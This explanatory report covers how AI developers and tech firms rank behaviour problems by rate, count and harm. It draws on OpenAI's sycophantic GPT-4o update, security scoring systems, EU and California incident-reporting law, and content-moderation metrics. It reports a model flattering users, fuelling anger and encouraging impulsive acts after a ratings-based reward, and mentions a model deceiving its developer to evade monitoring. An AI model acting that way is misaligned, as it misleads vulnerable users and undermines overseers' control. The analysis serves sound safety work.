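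Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were working on related problems. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update.

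OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was complete about two days after the change to the instructions.

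The user test could not have settled the matter even with many more participants, because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like being flattered. Ratings of Claude had the same weakness.

User ratings had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

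Early triage would have favoured delaying the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a two-day rollout would expose a very large number of people to any fault. The possible harm included effects on users' mental health, which a rollback cannot undo. A delay would have had little downside, because OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle.

That argument is easier to make in hindsight. Testers may feel that many harmless updates are slightly off, and a company that blocked every update that felt off would release very little. OpenAI doesn't report how often such concerns have been right. A developer could find out by having testers record their concerns before every launch and comparing them with what happened.

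OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and user tests look good. It also added sycophancy to its release tests and planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback.

### How security teams choose what to patch

Computer security teams have been making this kind of decision for longer. Researchers publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) each year, and no organisation can patch them all at once. Security teams use several scoring systems to decide which to patch first, and each measures something different.

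The most widely used is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formula for version 3. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, it is

score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

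C, I and A measure the damage to confidentiality (whether an attacker can read data), integrity (whether they can change it) and availability (whether they can make the system unusable). Exploitability is 8.22 times the product of four numbers, which represent whether an attack can come over the network, how complex it is, what access the attacker needs first and whether a user has to do something. The score is zero if the impact is zero.

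This formula does not include how many computers have the flaw or whether anyone is attacking them. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". Organisations can adjust the basic score for threats and for their own systems, but the score in public databases usually leaves out these adjustments.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the missing probability. A machine-learning model uses data such as published attack code and observed attacks to predict, every day, the chance that someone will exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. It ignores how much damage an attack would do. Hellsten and colleagues extend the forecast to a year with the same kind of formula that turns a risk per conversation into a risk per user:

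chance in a year = 1 − (1 − chance in 30 days)^(365/30)

A flaw with a 1% chance of being exploited in 30 days has an 11.5% chance of being exploited in a year if the monthly chance stays the same, but that chance often changes. Tan and colleagues found, in a study summarised by Hellsten and colleagues, that the EPSS scores of an average of 677 flaws changed each day.

A low probability of exploitation can be misleading on its own. Hellsten and colleagues studied a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. Substation equipment gets very low EPSS scores because criminals can't easily make money from attacking it, but an attack could cut off electricity.

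Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision. CISA (2022), the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, publishes a version that asks four questions:

1. Are attackers already using the flaw, has someone published a way to use it, or neither?
2. Can attackers automate the attack?
3. Would they get partial or total control of the affected software?
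4. How much would an attack affect essential services and people's well-being?

The answers lead to one of four decisions. For "Track" and "Track*", CISA recommends patching on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for "Track*". "Attend" means patching sooner, and "Act" means patching as soon as possible.

Evidence of attacks has a large effect on the decision. A flaw that attackers could exploit automatically, that gives total control and that could kill people gets "Attend" if nobody has attacked it or published a method, and "Act" if attacks are under way. But a flaw under attack still gets only "Track" if attackers can't automate it and its effects on services and people are low.

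CISA requires analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption from past events rather than answer "unknown". They must also record when they assessed whether attacks were happening, since that can change quickly. What the affected devices do matters more than how many there are, so a flaw in a few machines that provide an essential service can outrank one in many unimportant machines. Irreversible harm to the public, such as multiple likely deaths, always gets the highest rating on the fourth question.

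An AI developer could ask much the same questions about a behaviour problem: whether it has harmed real users, whether it can spread without anyone's effort, how badly it can go wrong, and who depends on the affected feature. In CISA's tree, an available patch or workaround doesn't change the priority, which makes sense for an agency advising thousands of organisations. But a developer controls its own product, so it can remove the urgency by switching off a feature and then rank the underlying fault in the ordinary way.

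Systems for ranking security flaws seldom agree. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months in 2024. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. CVSS put more than half of the flaws in its three highest occupied bands, which doesn't help a team decide what to patch first. EPSS put four flaws in its top three bands.

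Koscinski and colleagues also criticise EPSS because fewer than 20% of the flaws that attackers later exploited had ever scored above 50% beforehand. But if exploitation is rare, even an accurate forecast will seldom exceed 50%, and a team could still do well by patching flaws with a 10% chance of exploitation before those with a 0.1% chance. A more serious problem, which Hellsten and colleagues report from the same study, is that over 22% of the exploited flaws had no EPSS score before attackers used them, so a team that treats a missing score as zero would put these last.

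The systems can disagree without any of them being wrong, since severity and probability are different quantities. Problems arise when a team uses one as if it were the other. Ranking by CVSS alone is like ranking behaviour problems by harm weight without their counts, and ranking by EPSS alone is like ranking them by rate without their harm.

### When the law requires a report

Some incidents also trigger legal duties, whatever place the developer gives them in its own order. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

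- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

EU rules generally give providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement, meaning one that harms people across several member states. These deadlines will have little practical effect for now, because the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025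 to report serious incidents without undue delay.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models and uses a narrower term, "critical safety incident". The term includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also includes loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if either results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury,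 they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

| Law | Does harm matter? | Does the number of people matter? | Does the rate matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | One person can be enough, but wide spread can shorten the deadline | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, though for deception a higher risk is enough | Only in the definition of catastrophic risk | No |

Neither law would require a developer to report problem A just because it affects 50,000 conversations a month, or problem B just because it affects one in five. If a chatbot's advice led to a single death, the developer might have to report it in the EU but probably not under SB 53, unless the developer had also lost control of the model or the incident met another of the law's conditions. A developer therefore needs a way to pick out individual grave cases as they arrive, because it can't tell from a failure rate or a monthly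 total that one of them has started a legal deadline.

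## How rates and counts have set priorities at technology companies

Technology companies have ranked their failures by rate or count for more than 25 years. They have sometimes used these numbers to decide what engineers worked on next, and sometimes only to describe how large a problem was, while setting priorities on another basis.

### Crash reports at Microsoft

By the late 1990s, tens of millions of computers ran Windows and Office, and Microsoft's programmers could no longer judge error reports one at a time. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes Windows Error Reporting, which Microsoft introduced in 1999. When a program crashes or freezes, Windows asks the user for permission to send Microsoft a report. An early motto of the team was "data not decibels", meaning that programmers should fix the bugs that affected the most users, not those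 the loudest customers complained about.

One bug can cause thousands of crashes, so the system sorts reports into "buckets". Ideally, each bucket holds every report caused by one bug and no others. The user's computer first assigns a bucket based on which program failed and at which instruction. For more than 90% of reports, Microsoft needs nothing else and adds one to the bucket's count. For the rest, the computer also sends data such as part of its memory. Microsoft's servers then apply about 500 rules to help identify the code that probably caused the failure, and move the report to a better bucket if necessary.

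Programmers sort the buckets by number of reports and start with the largest. Some first combine the buckets that involve the same function in the code, because these often share a cause. Neither method weights reports by harm, so a crash that destroys an afternoon's work counts as much as a program that stops responding for five seconds.

A ranking this simple can work because a few bugs cause most of the reports. The figures below compare the buckets that hold the top quarter of reports with those that hold the bottom quarter, in a trial of Office 2010 among 9,000 of Microsoft's own users.

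| Program | Share of buckets holding the top quarter of reports | Share of buckets holding the bottom quarter | Reports per bucket, top relative to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | 0.227% | 88.4% | about 390 times |
| PowerPoint | 0.106% | 91.4% | about 860 times |
| Outlook | 0.058% | 93.1% | about 1,600 times |
| Word | 0.057% | 91.7% | about 1,600 times |

The top 20 bugs accounted for 30% to 50% of all reports, and within three weeks programmers had fixed bugs responsible for more than 22% of them.

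When one bug causes hundreds of times as many crashes as another, modest differences in severity or in the effort to fix them won't change which should come first. Problem A affects only 1.25 times as many conversations as problem B, so those differences matter much more. Frequencies were also close in GPT-5.4, where the most frequent problem that Williams and colleagues measured was only about 30% more common than the third.

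Counts also become less useful for setting priorities as programmers work down the list. The 500 largest buckets accounted for 65% of all reports for Windows Vista but 58% for its first service pack, which came out after Microsoft had fixed many of the most common bugs.

Mistakes in sorting can change the order too. In the Office trial, up to 37% of PowerPoint's reports may have been in the wrong bucket because the system had split one bug across several buckets. If A lost 37% of its cases, it would appear to have 31,500 and rank below B. The opposite mistake is to put several bugs in one bucket. According to the 2011 version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, this may have affected up to 14% of crash reports from the core of Windows in 2008. This mistake tends to correct itself, because reports of the second bug keep arriving after programmers have fixed the first. A split can go unnoticed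 until someone investigates a second bucket and recognises the same bug.

The system counts reports, not users. In February 2007, malware made the Windows desktop crash repeatedly, and reports from infected machines rose from zero to almost 1.2 million a day. They came from relatively few computers, one of which sent 27,000 reports. The counts also depend on users' willingness to report. Glerum and colleagues estimate that Microsoft received reports of 40% to 50% of errors on Windows XP and 70% to 80% on Vista. If the two had failed equally often, Vista would have seemed to fail about 1.7 times as often as XP.

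In 2007, a count changed a manufacturer's priorities almost by itself. Microsoft noticed a rise in crashes on computers with a particular processor and contacted its manufacturer, which had already found and documented the fault but had not known that it occurred so often. The manufacturer released a fix immediately, and within two days reports fell to 20% of their peak.

Programmers also used rates, but to find causes. In one investigation, 96% of the computers reporting a certain error had a particular driver from an outside company installed, a far higher share than among Windows computers in general. That company then found the bug in its code. OpenAI traced its goblins similarly, by looking for a group in which they were unusually common.

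### Shares of views at Facebook and YouTube

Windows can usually tell when a program has crashed, but deciding whether a post is hate speech takes judgement. The harm a post does also depends on how many people see it. Facebook (2019) argued that content causes harm by being seen, and that views are very unevenly spread, so a measure of harmful content should take views into account. Its parent company, now called Meta, still uses this measure, which it calls prevalence:

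prevalence = views of content that breaks the rules / all views of content

Meta estimates the share of views that are of violating content by having reviewers label a random sample of views. For some kinds of violation, it samples more heavily where violations are likely. It publishes a range, such as 0.18% to 0.20%, to allow for sampling error. If a violation is too rare to measure, Meta gives only an upper limit.

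Most of these figures share a denominator, all views on the platform, so ranking by them gives the same order as ranking by count. The same is true of Williams and colleagues' rates per reply. The figures also don't show how common harmful views are within a particular community. Prevalence can fall even when the number of harmful views doesn't. If people viewed twice as much harmless content and the same amount of harmful content, prevalence would fall by almost half.

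Meta's measure is also based on the assumption that impact is proportional to views. This is more plausible for a gory video than for a threat against a named person, which can do great harm even if only that person sees it.

Facebook had earlier emphasized the share of removed content that its systems found before any user reported it. For hate speech, this share rose from 23.6% to over 97%. But Facebook (2021) pointed out that the share doesn't measure how much content the company misses. If automatic systems remove 97 posts and users report another three, the share is 97% whether ten harmful posts remain on the site or 10,000. The company therefore called prevalence its most important metric.

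YouTube introduced a similar measure in 2021, the violative view rate, the share of video views on videos that break its rules, excluding spam. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* calls it the company's primary metric for its responsibility work. The article compares a video that stays up for more than a day but gets 100 views with one that gets thousands of views in the few hours before its removal. The first looks worse if YouTube measures how long removal takes, but far more people see the second.

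Google's *Transparency Report* puts the rate at 0.63% to 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017, 0.16% to 0.18% in the last quarter of 2020, and 0.08% to 0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. The published rate combines all kinds of violation except spam, so YouTube can't tell from it alone which kind to work on next.

Meta now publishes its figures twice a year. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) found little change in most areas but gave these exceptions:

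| Type of content | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta attributes the fall in nudity to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and the rise in violence to events in the world.

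Prevalence can also change because reviewers label content differently. On Instagram, the figure for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% during the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributes this to changes in reviewers' training and procedures in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The apparent rise of about half is proportionally as large as the rise in violent content on Instagram in the table. Meta also said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, so some of the changes in the table could come from the new method. Similarly, a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised YouTube's rate in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

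### Which posts Meta reviews first

Meta uses prevalence to measure how much harmful content people saw in the past quarter. It uses other measures to decide which post in the queue reviewers should open next.

Facebook's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported. Many of these broke no rule or did little harm. *How We Review Content* (Facebook, 2020) describes a queue ordered by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. The system may remove a post without a reviewer if it rates a violation as nearly certain. Meta's 2024 explanation of how it prioritises content still listed the same three factors.

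Meta doesn't say how it combines the factors. If harm is proportional to views, the natural way is to multiply them:

expected harm = chance of a violation × harm per view × further views expected

These invented posts show the effect:

| Post | Chance of a violation | Harm per view | Further views | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 90% | 1 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Graphic video | 60% | 5 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
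| Dangerous hoax | 20% | 40 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

This ranking puts the video first, whereas a queue ordered by the chance of a violation would start with the insult, which does the least harm. The ranking uses expected views rather than views so far because a review can prevent only future harm. A developer triaging a fast-growing problem should do the same.

Meta also changes the order of reviews because it uses reviewers' decisions to train its automatic systems, and many decisions about user reports did little to improve those systems. Settling a difficult new kind of case may improve the handling of thousands of later posts, so the benefit of reviewing a post can be much larger than the harm the post itself does.

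Meta uses prevalence to judge its overall performance, and severity, spread and likelihood to decide what its reviewers do each day. A chatbot developer could similarly track its total number of bad conversations from month to month but choose fixes by the harm each would prevent.

### Small percentages and missing harms

A very small rate can still mean many failures, as Meta acknowledges about prevalence. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter, and Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. That could mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. Meta also reports that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, which is a much higher rate for the same errors because it divides them by the number of removals instead of the number of items posted.

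Arturo Bejar goes further, arguing that the companies' definitions leave out much of the harm. According to *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, partly because his daughter had repeatedly received unwanted sexual advances on the app. She reported them, and he says the company did nothing.

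Bejar's team asked Instagram users what they had experienced in the previous seven days. Among users under 16, 26% had witnessed hostility towards someone because of race, religion or identity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles*. More than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after seeing other people's posts, and 13% had received unwanted sexual advances. In November 2023, Bejar told a Senate subcommittee that Meta "was grading its own homework" with narrow definitions of harm.

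Survey results of this size seem to contradict prevalence figures of a fraction of a percent, but much of the gap could come from the different units. The survey counts people over a week, while prevalence counts views. When Facebook first published a prevalence for bullying and harassment in 2021, the figure for Instagram was 5 to 6 views in every 10,000, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* (2021). Someone who looks at 200 posts a day sees 1,400 in a week. If each view carries an independent risk of 5.5 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one such post in a week is

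1 − (1 − 0.00055)^1,400 ≈ 54%

On the same assumptions, a prevalence of only about 2 in 10,000 would be enough for 26% of users to see hostile content in a week. The real risk varies between users, so fewer of them would see any at the same prevalence. Even so, Bejar's 26% and a very low prevalence could both be right.

The calculation can't account for the harms that prevalence leaves out. Meta's figures don't cover private messages, where someone could make an unwanted sexual advance. The bullying figure excluded cases that Facebook needed more information to judge, such as a report from the victim, so it would not count a remark that looks friendly to a reviewer but is cruel to the person it refers to. A post that makes a teenager feel worse about themselves may not break any rules.

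Meta spokeswoman Nkechi Nneji responded to Bejar's testimony by saying that the company had worked with parents and experts to introduce more than 30 tools to support teenagers (Michigan Public, 2023). Her response doesn't show whether the tools reduced the harms in the survey. Meta could find out by repeating the survey and comparing users who had the tools with similar users who did not.

Surveys have limits too. People may misremember when something happened, they differ in what they consider hostile, and reviewers can't use a survey to identify which post to remove. But a survey can reveal a harm that no rule covers. Sampling would leave that harm out of the ranking, however large the sample, because it has no category. AI developers can miss harms in the same way if they count only breaches of their written rules. Sheahan's search for conversations in which users grew upset is closer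 to Bejar's survey, since it starts with the user's experience.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) published estimates of how many users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency, suicidal intent or unusual attachment to the chatbot. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users:

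| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The same person can appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count some people twice. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

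OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates considerably, because the conversations are so rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 for psychosis or mania would wrongly flag about 800,000 people a week, more than the estimate of 560,000.

The figures count people who may be in distress, not people whom ChatGPT answered badly. To count the people it answered badly, OpenAI would have to multiply the 560,000 by the share who received a bad reply, but it gives only the relative improvement from its GPT-5 update. That was about 65% for conversations about mental health and about suicide, and about 80% for those about emotional reliance. If 10% of the 560,000 had been getting a bad reply each week, a 65% cut would lower the number from 56,000 to 19,600. If 1% had, it would fall from 5,600 to 1,960.

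OpenAI's test results can't fill this gap because the company chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. The updated model met the company's standard in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for its predecessor. Clinicians also differed somewhat on what counts as a bad reply, agreeing with each other 71% to 77% of the time when they judged the same replies.

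In OpenAI's later work on predicting model behaviour, Williams and colleagues found unsafe assistance with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. If 0.05% of messages (50 in every 100,000) still showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, about 7% of the replies to them would have been unsafe. This estimate is very uncertain because the two sources cover different periods and define the subject differently. Some of the unsafe replies may also have been to messages that OpenAI's first classifier would not have flagged.

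OpenAI says it began its work on mental health conditions with psychosis and mania because emergencies of this kind are fairly common and the symptoms are usually severe. Depression is also common, but OpenAI's existing work on suicide already covered its most acute form. The choice therefore depended on how common and severe a condition was and whether other work already dealt with it. Clinicians whom OpenAI consulted supported the choice.

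The 0.07% estimate describes the size of a problem that OpenAI had chosen partly on clinical grounds. OpenAI doesn't say that it ranked conditions by a calculated number or that the estimate determined its choice. Anthropic's choice of relationship guidance is a clearer example of a count setting a priority, because Anthropic gave the number of sycophantic conversations as its reason.

Platformer hoped that within six months or a year OpenAI would publish new figures showing whether its changes had made the harms less common. The rows of the table need different measures of success. People have psychosis and suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, so the number who mention them could fall just because ChatGPT had driven those users away. The share of bad replies is a better measure for these conditions. ChatGPT can itself cause emotional attachment, so the number of attached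 users is worth reducing. OpenAI also cautions that its later figures may not be comparable with its first ones because its methods are still changing.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some search results, show how much a very low failure rate depends on how it is defined. In May 2024, after people shared absurd examples online, Google said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview.

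Google's figure covers only overviews that broke a content policy, so it leaves out errors such as a false date or a bad recipe that break no policy. Because it is based on unique queries, it also counts each wording once, whether one person typed it or a million did. Meta and YouTube chose to count views because views are distributed so unevenly. If a single popular query produced a harmful overview, Google's figure would hardly change, but a share of views could rise noticeably.

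Suppose an outside test of accuracy found that 9% of a search engine's overviews were wrong. If the engine handled 10 billion searches a month and showed an overview for one in five, it would show 2 billion overviews, and 180 million of them would be wrong. Applying the 9% to all 10 billion searches would give 900 million, which is five times too many because four in five searches had no overview.

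Even the smaller total is based on the assumption that overviews fail as often in ordinary use as in the test. Test writers like questions with one short, easily checked answer, and they often choose hard ones. Many people use a search engine to find a website or compare products, so the test's 9% failure rate could be too high or too low for their searches. A company could fairly object to a headline total based on such a test, but it could also measure the failure rate itself by drawing a random sample of the overviews people saw and having independent reviewers check them. Repeating the check for medical questions, shopping and other subjects would show which errors affect the most people.
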